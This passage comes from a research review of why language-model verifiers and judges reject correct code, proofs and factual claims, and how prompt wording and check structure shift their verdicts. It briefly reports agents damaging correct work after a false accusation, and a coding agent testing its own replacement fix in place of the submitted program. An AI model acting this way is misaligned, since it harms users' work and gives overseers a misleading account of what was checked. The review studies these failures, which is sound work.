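| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

All six models rejected more correct programs under the full prompt, though GPT-6 Luna's increase was barely distinguishable from chance. False acceptances were already down to 1.0% under the verdict-only prompt and fell only to 0.8% under the full prompt, so the extra strictness caught almost no additional bugs.

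Even these figures are probably too high. Farrag later searched for inputs that would break the "correct" programs that models had rejected, and found real defects in 79 of the 424. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the program returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Many of the Java programs failed on very large or negative numbers. Models had often spotted these defects. For 29 of the 39 faulty programs exposed in one round of checks, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect.

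With the labels corrected, false rejections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit still count as correct, they rose from 5.0% to 8.7%. The search focused on programs that models had rejected, so it may have missed defects in accepted programs, which would make the corrected rates slightly too low. Still, the audit makes it likely that some of the "boundary errors" and "logic errors" that Jin and Chen counted as imaginary were real.

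But bad labels can't explain most of the difference between the two studies. With the original labels and scoring method, Farrag's models rejected 14.9% of the correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and 20.3% under the full one. Jin and Chen's five models averaged 41.9% and 60.7%. The full prompt raised the rejection rate by similar factors, 1.37 and 1.45, but Farrag's newer models started from a much lower rate. Farrag also changed the system prompt and sampling settings, so better models are the most obvious explanation for the lower rates but not the only possible one.

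Stronger models from the same companies were less affected. Under the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, 1.9 points more than its verdict-only rate, while the smaller Haiku's rate rose by 7.8 points. Qwen 3.7 Plus's rate rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, compared with 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

Farrag's models ran with reasoning enabled, so they could reason privately before writing the verdict. The argument about the order of verdict and explanation therefore doesn't apply to them. The prompt's hint of a fault may have influenced that reasoning, or the reasoning itself may have made the models stricter. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

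Models can also over-reject when the prompt doesn't ask for fixes. GPT-6 Luna rejected about a quarter of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict. Farrag cites RTLReviewBench, a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

The full prompt does have a benefit for developers, because when the models rightly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. But when they changed programs that still counted as correct after the relabelling, 35 of the 121 fixes failed the tests or did not run.

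Asking for a fix can also distract a model from the code under review. In a small additional test, OpenAI's Codex coding agent reviewed the HumanEval programs under the full prompt with permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the original program had failed. The agent rejected 18.2% of the correct programs, about twice the HumanEval average for the six models without tools.

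### Finding problems in one's own answer

Models asked to find problems in their own answers often abandon correct ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. The review prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."

On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, so it must have changed at least about half of its correct answers to wrong ones. When asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". After being instructed to find problems with its answer, it responded that fencing swords are usually blunt and switched to "competition", although the sword in the question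 was sharp.

GPT-4's accuracy fell much less on the same test, from 82.0% to 79.5%. On grade-school mathematics it fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell by less than a point. The researchers suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible enough that a model may switch to one after being told to doubt its first choice.

More neutral wording helped some models but not others. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and to report any serious problems, its accuracy on 200 CommonSenseQA questions fell from 84.0% to 81.5%, a loss of just five answers. When it was prompted to decide whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems, its accuracy fell to 74.5%. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 64.0% to 37.5% even with the neutral wording.

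An experiment in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of assuming a fault. Chang and Geng gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 different kinds of feedback on cause-and-effect questions that each had answered correctly, about 49 per model.

| Feedback on a correct answer | GPT-4 Turbo: changed to a wrong answer | GPT-5.2: changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
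| "Are you sure?" | 6.1% | 0% |
| Told that it was incorrect, with no reasons | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| A critique of its causal reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| The same kind of critique, and told that it was incorrect | 10.2% | 27.1% |

Criticism alone did not make the models abandon any correct answers, but adding a false statement that the answer was wrong did. The samples are small, and GPT-5.2 got about 99% of the full question set wrong in this run, compared with 3.7% two months earlier. The researchers suspect that the model behind the service had changed. The GPT-4 Turbo result doesn't have that problem. Telling a model that it has made a mistake also puts much more pressure on it to change its answer than asking it to list faults.

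Agents can act on a false accusation, not just agree with it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) blamed agents' correct work for a later problem it had not caused. The worst of 14 recent models damaged the work in 60% of runs.

Models also abandon correct answers to science questions because of problems they imagine. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models without built-in reasoning reviewed their own answers. They made 342 correct answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones. In about 70% of the 342 cases, the model had criticized the correct answer for a problem that didn't exist. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where the first answer was most likely to be right.

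More recent results are better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-review raised average accuracy across five models on every test they tried. But average accuracy can rise even when many right answers become wrong, because a model that gets most questions wrong has many more wrong answers to fix than right ones to spoil. The table shows the share of initially right answers that became wrong, calculated from the paper's figures.

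| Model | Logic formulas | Hard reasoning, short answers | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | <1% | 3% | 27% |

The prompt for logic formulas told the model to be a "strict, skeptical" verifier and to check the formula one clause at a time, which is easy to do exactly. The model lost hardly any right answers. The prompt for the hard reasoning questions also asked for a "strict, skeptical" reviewer, but it said to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to flag only specific errors. The prompt for the expert questions lacked these safeguards. It asked the reviewer to identify flaws and return only a critique, and most models lost more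 than half of their right answers.

The expert questions were also far harder, so that last prompt may not be to blame. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 22 of 200 right at first, and some of those were surely guesses, which a model gives up easily. The table does show that skeptical wording need not cause false rejections when the model has an exact way to check the answer.

### From code to factual claims

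None of these experiments used ordinary factual claims to compare asking for a verdict alone with asking for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version. The results from common-sense, causal and materials questions make it unlikely that the effect is limited to code, but its size in fact-checking has not been measured.

The effect is probably smaller when models verify short factual claims than when they review code. A program has to work on every permitted input, so a reviewer can nearly always think of an untested case. A model can find far less to object to in a short claim about when a tower opened. People also expect criticism in code review, and models have probably learned that expectation from their training data.

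Other differences suggest the opposite. A reviewer can settle a dispute about code by running it, but a disputed claim often has no comparable test, so it is more like the expert questions than the logic formulas. A fact-checking model may also add requirements, rejecting a supported claim because the evidence omits a detail that isn't in the claim. Similarly, the tax models in Sadowski and Chudziak's test called complete cases incomplete because the taxpayer's age was missing.

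Like Jin and Chen's full prompt, a fact-checking prompt that ends "if the claim is false, explain why and rewrite it" asks for extra work only after a rejection. It is safest to assume that this will increase false rejections somewhat, more so in weaker models.

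## How many separate checks add up to a rejection

Many verifiers in effect split a claim into parts, check each part, and reject the claim if any check fails. Liu and colleagues' strictest prompt stated this rule explicitly, but a model can also end up following it by writing a long list of doubts. Each added check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. How fast these mistakes add up depends on whether the checks err independently and on what the verifier does with an objection.

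### The arithmetic of ten checks

Suppose a verifier runs k checks on a true claim, and each check wrongly fails with probability p. If the mistakes are independent, all k checks pass with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of rejecting a true claim = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each check wrongly fails 5% of true claims, a verifier with ten checks rejects 40% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each of the ten checks could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of true claims.

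The extra checks also catch more false claims. Suppose a verifier runs ten checks on a false claim with one faulty part. The check on that part detects the fault 60% of the time, and each of the other nine wrongly fails 5% of the time. All ten pass with probability 0.4 × 0.95^9, or about 25%, so the verifier rejects the claim about 75% of the time. About 15 of those 75 percentage points are cases where the check on the faulty part passed and a check on a correct part failed. An accuracy score counts these rejections as correct.

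Checking only the faulty part would give a d′ of 1.9, but the fault's location isn't known in advance. Running all ten checks gives a d′ of 0.9. Checking one part at random would reject only 10.5% of such false claims, for a d′ of 0.4. So checking every part makes sense when the fault could be anywhere, but checks on parts that are very unlikely to be wrong mostly add false rejections.

### Over-verification in misinformation detection

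Reasoning models may run many checks without being told to. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label news items as real or fake. The reasoning models they compared wrote more verification steps than standard models and labelled more items fake. The researchers call this over-verification and explain it by the any-failure rule, meaning that if a single step concludes that something is fake, the model tends to give that verdict for the whole item.

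On GossipCop++, which has 500 real and 500 fake items, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b caught 85% of the fake items (its recall), but only 55% of the items it labelled fake really were (its precision). For Llama 3.1 70B, a standard model, recall was 50% and precision 61%. (These figures, and those in the table below, are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores.)

Another test set included a real article about coral bleaching. Llama found no obvious contradictions and accepted it. gpt-oss-120b found most of it plausible but objected that a figure of 99.7% seemed extreme and that "very very severe" was informal. It answered "likely fake". A small Qwen3 reasoning model wrote about ten times as much as Llama and rejected the article over the same 99.7% figure.

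Wang and colleagues measured how much each step contributed by deleting it from the written reasoning and seeing how the probability of the verdict changed:

contribution = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps except this one)

A step has a negative contribution if the verdict was more probable without it. About 43% of steps had negative contributions in reasoning that reached the right verdict, compared with 42% in reasoning that reached the wrong one. Most contributions were close to zero, where the sign means little. A step can also count against a verdict for a good reason, for example by raising a fair doubt that a later step resolves. The result suggests that many steps are useless, but not that they push the model towards "fake".

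The comparison between models also doesn't show that extra steps cause the leaning, because the models differ in much more than the number of steps they write. A better test is to make the same model write more. The paper's results allow a rough version of this test, since the researchers ran each model with a plain prompt and with a step-by-step prompt. Each cell gives the GossipCop++ result for the plain prompt, then for the step-by-step prompt.

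| Model | Real items rejected | Fake items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 69% → 70% | 15% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 9% → 12% | 60% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% → 2% | 50% → 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% → 24% | 31% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% → 5% | 51% → 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14% → 21% | 51% → 54% |

With the step-by-step prompt, Llama's average output grew from 191 to 938 tokens, and the model became far more lenient. Two other models also became more lenient. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a reasoning model, rejected few real items under either prompt. So although long reasoning and strictness go together in some models, gpt-oss-120b's strictness probably has another cause, perhaps its training.

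The content of the steps may matter more than their number. When a prompt had gpt-oss-120b first identify the persuasion tactics in an item, its false rejections on the test set with the coral article fell from 41% to 19%, and its false acceptances fell from 6% to 4%.

### Re-checking the same answer

A reasoning model can also repeatedly check information that is already correct. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this self-doubt in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*. They used a language model to look for self-doubt in DeepSeek-R1 32B's solutions to mathematics problems, and found it in 6% of solutions to a set of grade-school problems and 62% of solutions to the harder MATH-500.

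Most of this re-checking did not harm the answer. DeepSeek-R1 32B got 92.4% of the MATH-500 problems right, so in at least 54% of all the problems it re-checked its work and still answered correctly. Unlike a verifier that rejects at the first objection, a model that re-checks its own work can examine an objection and dismiss it. The drawback is mainly the extra time and tokens.

Peng and colleagues then told the models to check first whether any information was missing and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, self-doubt in DeepSeek-R1 32B's solutions fell to 38%, their length fell by 30%, and accuracy rose slightly to 93.6%. On very easy problems, accuracy rose much more, from 72.9% to 89.6%. Peng and colleagues credit such gains mainly to less overthinking, but self-doubt on those problems fell by only about three points, so that drop can't explain most of the 17-point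 gain. The study also tested models on solving problems rather than judging claims, where lingering doubt might more easily lead a model to answer "no".

### When checks share their mistakes

The 40% figure for ten checks assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that checks the same thing repeatedly tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times on the same pairs of answers. The correlation between errors (ρ) was between 0.66 and 0.97, where 0 means no relation and 1 means every repeat makes the same mistakes.

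They predict the votes with a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own error rate instead of using one rate for all. For checks that must all pass, the model gives:

chance that all k pass = product of [(1 − p)s + i] / (s + i) for i = 0 to k − 1, where s = 1/ρ − 1

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.7, ten repeats reject about 10% of true claims, compared with 40% if the repeats were independent. But correlation also reduces the benefit of repeating a check. If one check catches a false claim 60% of the time, ten independent repeats would catch nearly every false claim, while ten repeats with ρ = 0.7 catch about 79%. Checks on different parts of a claim probably share fewer mistakes than exact repeats do, so ten of them should reject between 10% and 40% of true claims.

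Using different models helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Asking for chain-of-thought raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. Wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of these shared errors, although only 16.5% of all the pairs had that label. People disagree about many of the pairs, but even on the 179 clearest, the panel was equivalent to only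 2.7 independent votes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. Random errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote, but systematic errors that all the judges share remain, however many votes are added. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, random errors add up instead, because each new check can raise another mistaken objection.

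### When one objection rejects a proof

Rejecting on a single objection can still work well for mathematical proofs. A proof is valid only if every necessary step is, so one real gap is enough to reject it. Models also tend to accept correct proofs but miss errors in faulty ones, and a second or third reading may find what the first missed. If a system can generate many proofs, wrongly rejecting a good one may matter little.

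Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested several schemes that use multiple checks. In the most effective one, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. By these figures, d′, which measures how well the model tells faulty proofs from correct ones, rose only from 1.8 to 1.9, so the model mainly became stricter.

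However, many of the "correct" proofs had real errors. The researchers reviewed samples of the apparent false rejections by hand:

| Model | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The stronger models' objections were mostly correct, while the small Qwen model mostly invented faults, as models did in code review. The researchers were reviewing their own method and the samples are small, but the gap between the models is large, so a strict scheme is much safer with a strong model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, too many for any of these prompts to serve as a verifier alone.

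*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an even stricter rule in Nvidia's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. During its search, the system accepted a proof only if two versions of the same model gave it full marks in all 16 judgments. This was workable because the system wrote hundreds of attempts per problem, and it scored 30 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. But a unanimity rule can still accept a flawed proof if every judge misses the error. Both the system's own verifier and a separate jury of models gave too much credit to its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders.

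Requiring unanimity can also cause rejections that have nothing to do with the proof. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, examined a system that needed approval from three models and counted a failed call or unreadable reply as a rejection. In 10 of 12 verifications, at least one model failed in this way, so the system could not have accepted even a correct proof.

When judges are lenient, a suitable rule is to reject if several of them object, even if they are not a majority. In Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models judged feedback on students' programs, and most caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of it. Rejecting whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

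### Checking the objection before rejecting

A verifier can keep the any-objection rule but require a second check to confirm each objection. In the ten-check example, suppose the second check wrongly confirms one in ten baseless objections and correctly confirms nine in ten real ones. Wrongful failures fall from 5% to 0.5% per check, and the verifier rejects about 5% of true claims instead of 40%. It also rejects fewer false claims, 56% instead of 75%, but d′ doubles from 0.9 to 1.8.

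In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind for proofs. One stage searches the whole proof and its parts for possible errors. A second stage classifies each objection separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system scores the proof by the most serious objection.

The researchers compared this with asking gpt-oss-120b for many verdicts and counting the votes to reject. With false rejections limited to 5%, voting rejected 38% of the invalid proofs on a set of university competition problems, and extra votes soon stopped helping. Checking the objections raised the rate to 70%, and training the second stage raised it to 90%. With no false rejections allowed, neither voting nor the version with an untrained second stage could reject any invalid proofs on that set. The researchers chose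 the cut-offs using the test labels, so a user setting one in advance might do somewhat worse.

A second check helps most when it relies on different evidence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 programs without running them. When the vote split 4–3, the panel was right only 62% of the time, compared with 82% overall. In one case, it voted 4–3 to reject a correct program that counts the whole numbers of a given length that start or end with 1. One judge had derived an incorrect formula. Running a fifth of the program's tests gave the right verdict.

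Using such tests to replace one majority vote in each 4–3 split raised accuracy across all the programs from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests alone reached 87.6%, but they came from the same suite that defined which programs were correct, so they could never reject a correct one. For a factual claim, the nearest equivalent is to look up the disputed detail, such as the 99.7% in the coral article.

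## How the wording of the question and the claim changes the verdict

Models often favor one answer even when the prompt doesn't tell them to be skeptical. Which answer they favor depends on the model, the material and the form of the question. A tendency to answer "no" causes over-rejection only when "no" means the claim is false. An opinion in the prompt can also shift the verdict, and some wordings lead a model to answer a different question from the one the user meant.

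### The lean before any skeptical instruction

In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) reported early evidence that language models lean towards answering "false". They gave three models a passage and a statement about it, and asked whether the statement was true or false. The statements came from 2,290 yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions take several steps of reasoning. Each question produced two statements, one saying its answer is "yes" and the other saying it is "no". Exactly one is true, and judging either takes the same knowledge, so a model with no lean should make about as many mistakes on the true statements as on the false ones.

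| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 47% | 22% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the error rates, which leave out "unknown" answers. A c above 0 means that the model is stricter than an even-handed judge.)

All three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. One question asked whether quartz could be useful to humans in a world without plants or oxygen. ChatGPT answered "false" both to the statement that the answer is yes and to the statement that it is no. ChatGPT also leaned toward "no" when the researchers asked the questions directly, giving 614 wrong "no" answers and 77 wrong "yes" answers.

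GPT-4 leaned only mildly toward rejection, and the effect of wording on its verdicts may be the more useful finding. When each model first rewrote the passage and the statement in its own words, GPT-4's false rejections rose from 26% to 45% and its false acceptances fell from 18% to 10%. Its d′ fell only slightly, to 1.4, so the rewriting mostly made it stricter, partly because it sometimes reported that the passage held no relevant facts. The same step helped ChatGPT, whose false rejections fell from 47% to 38% while its false acceptances hardly changed.

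In the follow-up *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) traced part of the lean toward "no" to missing knowledge. Models tended to say "no" when they didn't know enough to answer. Relevant context generally reduced the lean, as did the option to answer "I don't know", while chain-of-thought tended to increase it. A model that says "no" because it lacks knowledge is in effect applying the support rule without being instructed to.

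More recent judges can be far stricter than GPT-4 was. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) used judge models to decide which new claims another model may learn. Some claims were about invented people, whom no model could know. Others altered a real fact, and the researchers counted some of these alterations as false and the rest as genuine changes. The judge also saw a source sentence for about half of the claims, and the prompt included a statement that any source given was correct. The table shows how often two small judges accepted each kind of claim.

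| Claim | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a real fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Changed real fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Changed real fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

The judges rejected every unsourced claim about an invented person, as a strict verifier should, because they had no grounds for accepting any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved the same way in a separate run. It approved about 2 of 170 false claims, and the true claims it rejected were almost exactly the ones that had no source.

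The changed facts are the more serious case. Both judges rejected most of them even when given a supporting source, and Metales and Grabenheinrich conclude that judges defend their own beliefs. But the researchers created these facts by replacing a true value with a false one and treating the result as true, so a judge that rejected it was right about the real world and wrong only under the rules of the test. The same behavior would still do harm with real news, such as the appointment of a new minister after a model's training data ended.

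Jain and colleagues' judges of programming feedback and Cai and colleagues' image judges instead accepted too much. Both were given plausible work to judge, whereas the gatekeepers were given bare claims that were unfamiliar or conflicted with what they had learned. That difference may explain much of the contrast, but no study has varied it while keeping the judge the same.

### Asking whether a claim is true or untrue

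Song and colleagues' first experiment can't show whether the models doubted the statements or just favoured the word "false", because "false" always meant rejection. To separate the two, a researcher has to reverse the question as well as the claim. The effects then come apart:

| What the model favours | "Is the claim true?" | "Is the claim false?" |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting the claim | More false rejections | More false rejections |
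| The word "no" | More false rejections | More false acceptances |
| Agreeing with the question | More false acceptances | More false rejections |

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the tendency to agree that is well known from surveys of people. The models instead tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. The effect on accuracy depended on the mistakes a model was already making. On one set of contract clauses, a model had given only nine wrong "yes" answers under the neutral wording, so a wording that produced more "no" answers made it less accurate. On another set, where Mistral Small had given 40 wrong "yes" answers, the same kind of change made it more accurate.

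Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges opposite versions of the same question on four tasks. For the truthfulness task, they took 1,000 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked separately whether each answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. Saying "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction, so exactly one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The other tasks were spotting toxic comments, judging grammar, and deciding whether a chatbot's reply would help with a forbidden goal.

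The table shows 10 of the 14 judges. The lean is the excess of "yes" answers, in percentage points, over all four tasks.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs, truthfulness | Contradictory pairs, average of four tasks | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 7.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.3% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
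| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

For GPT-5, the verdict on 56 of the 1,000 answers depended on which way round the question was asked. Small models contradicted themselves much more often. Answering at random would produce contradictions on 50% of pairs, and always answering "no" would produce them on all pairs, so Qwen2.5 3B's answers hardly depended on the question. Larger models aren't always consistent either. Qwen2.5 14B, which is not in the table, contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar pairs and 71% of the toxicity pairs.

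OpenAI's models leaned towards "no", the Llama models towards "yes", and the Qwen models went both ways. These leans look tiny because they are averaged over thousands of verdicts, most of which were consistent. If the researchers measured the lean from an even split, as their figures suggest, GPT-5 answered "no" to both questions in about four-fifths of its contradictions, and Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both in about four-fifths of its own. Answers also varied by task after adjusting for each model's lean, with truthfulness questions getting about three points fewer "yes" answers than average and grammar questions about three points more.

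The effect occurred even though every prompt in this experiment asked for chain-of-thought. Hwang and colleagues ran no version without it, so it is unknown whether reasoning made the effect smaller. The reasoning often just justified whichever answer the wording had favoured. In one example, a chatbot had written a fake security warning when asked for a phishing email. A judge answered yes when asked whether the reply gave usable help with phishing, reasoning that the warning would trick users into changing their credentials. The judge also answered yes when asked whether the reply avoided giving such help, reasoning that the warning told users to change their passwords and included no way of capturing them.

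Some of the contradictions may come from English usage rather than bias. People can answer "Is this not true?" with "no" and mean that it isn't true. A model that picked up this usage would seem to contradict itself while holding a steady opinion. It would answer "no" to both the plain and the negated question, as GPT-5 mostly did when it contradicted itself. A program that reads only the word "no" would still accept the false claim.

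### The word "no", the order of the options and the verdict itself

Reversing the question does not fully isolate the cause of a yes-no bias, because in a prompt that ends "Answer yes or no", "no" is a particular word, the option printed last and the negative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these factors in 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The questions were 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They had no right answers, so the study measured only consistency.

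For each dilemma, Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate trial, whether it opposed it. The overall pull is then:

pull = P("yes" to "approve?") + P("yes" to "oppose?") − 1

A consistent model scores 0 because it doesn't oppose what it approves of. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

Huang ran every question twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" first, to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. Switching the order reverses a bias toward a position but not a bias toward a word. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall bias of −0.91, meaning it answered "no" to nearly everything. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the last option. With "no" first, the two biases opposed each other,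 and the overall bias was about −0.49.

A third set of trials replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. Each letter stood for the affirmative verdict in half of the trials and the negative verdict in the other half, so any remaining preference had to be for the verdict itself.

| Model, without reasoning | Overall pull | From the word | From the position | For the affirmative verdict, with A and B |
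|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models favoured a particular word and a particular position on the page, but had no measurable preference for rejection itself. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, looked almost perfectly consistent when the answers were "yes" and "no", but preferred to affirm when they were neutral letters. On a dilemma where it was evenly split, a pull of +0.42 would mean affirming approval and opposition about 71% of the time each. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with a pull of about +0.3 towards affirming.

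Huang correctly describes this as a hidden bias that a reversed yes-or-no question can't expose. But it may not affect a user who only asks Luna for "yes" or "no", since Luna's answers in that form were nearly consistent. Perhaps a bias towards the word "no" cancels the bias towards affirming. The practical danger is changing the labels, for example from "yes" and "no" to "A" and "B", and assuming that the model will stay equally strict.

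Reasoning reduced some of these pulls. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull by 0.70, to around −0.2, and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. As Luna's reasoning effort increased, its preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22, while its overall pull stayed near −0.08. These results are more encouraging than the 2025 finding that chain-of-thought tends to strengthen a lean towards "no", but the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls.

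Moral dilemmas probably exaggerate the problem. A person who is torn may sensibly say that she neither approves nor opposes, but the scoring treats that as a pull towards "no". The pulls were largest on dilemmas where the model had almost no preference, and they vanished where it had a strong one. Most factual claims are easier to decide than whether to sacrifice a life, which fits the much lower contradiction rates that Hwang and colleagues found in large models. The form of the question could still matter a lot on borderline claims, where a verifier is already most likely to be wrong.

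The pulls toward particular answers come from making the model choose between options listed in the prompt. Huang let 21 of the 23 model settings state a decision in free text, which a second model then labelled. Two labelling models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the responses. Ranking the dilemmas by these decisions also gave much the same order as ranking them by the models' numerical ratings.

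### Questions that assume an answer

Ordinary users rarely ask neutral questions. They mention what they have heard, or ask in a way that assumes the answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such wording using health questions with established answers. One neutral question was "Can dupixent treat eczema?" A believing form began "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema" and asked how the treatment works. A doubting form was "I've heard that Dupixent can treat eczema. I don't believe that. Right?"

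Dupixent does treat eczema, so the believing form of the question implies the right answer and the doubting form implies the wrong one. The reverse is true for a treatment that doesn't work. The table shows how many questions each model got right without any documents to consult, converted from the paper's percentages. Each cell lists the results for questions that implied the right answer, were neutral, and implied the wrong answer, in that order.

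| Model | General health, out of 27 | COVID-19, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25, 24, 18 | 20, 19, 20 |
| GPT-5 | 23, 22, 18 | 21, 19, 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19, 19, 17 | 19, 19, 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 22, 17, 14 | 21, 19, 21 |
| Phi-4 | 20, 18, 15 | 21, 21, 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22, 22, 16 | 20, 20, 19 |

On general health questions, all six models did worse when the question assumed the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 fell from 88.9% to 66.7%. On COVID-19 questions, the effect was weak and uneven, and two models did better with a wrong assumption than with a neutral question. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models harder against pandemic misinformation. There were so few questions that one or two different answers would change many of these comparisons.

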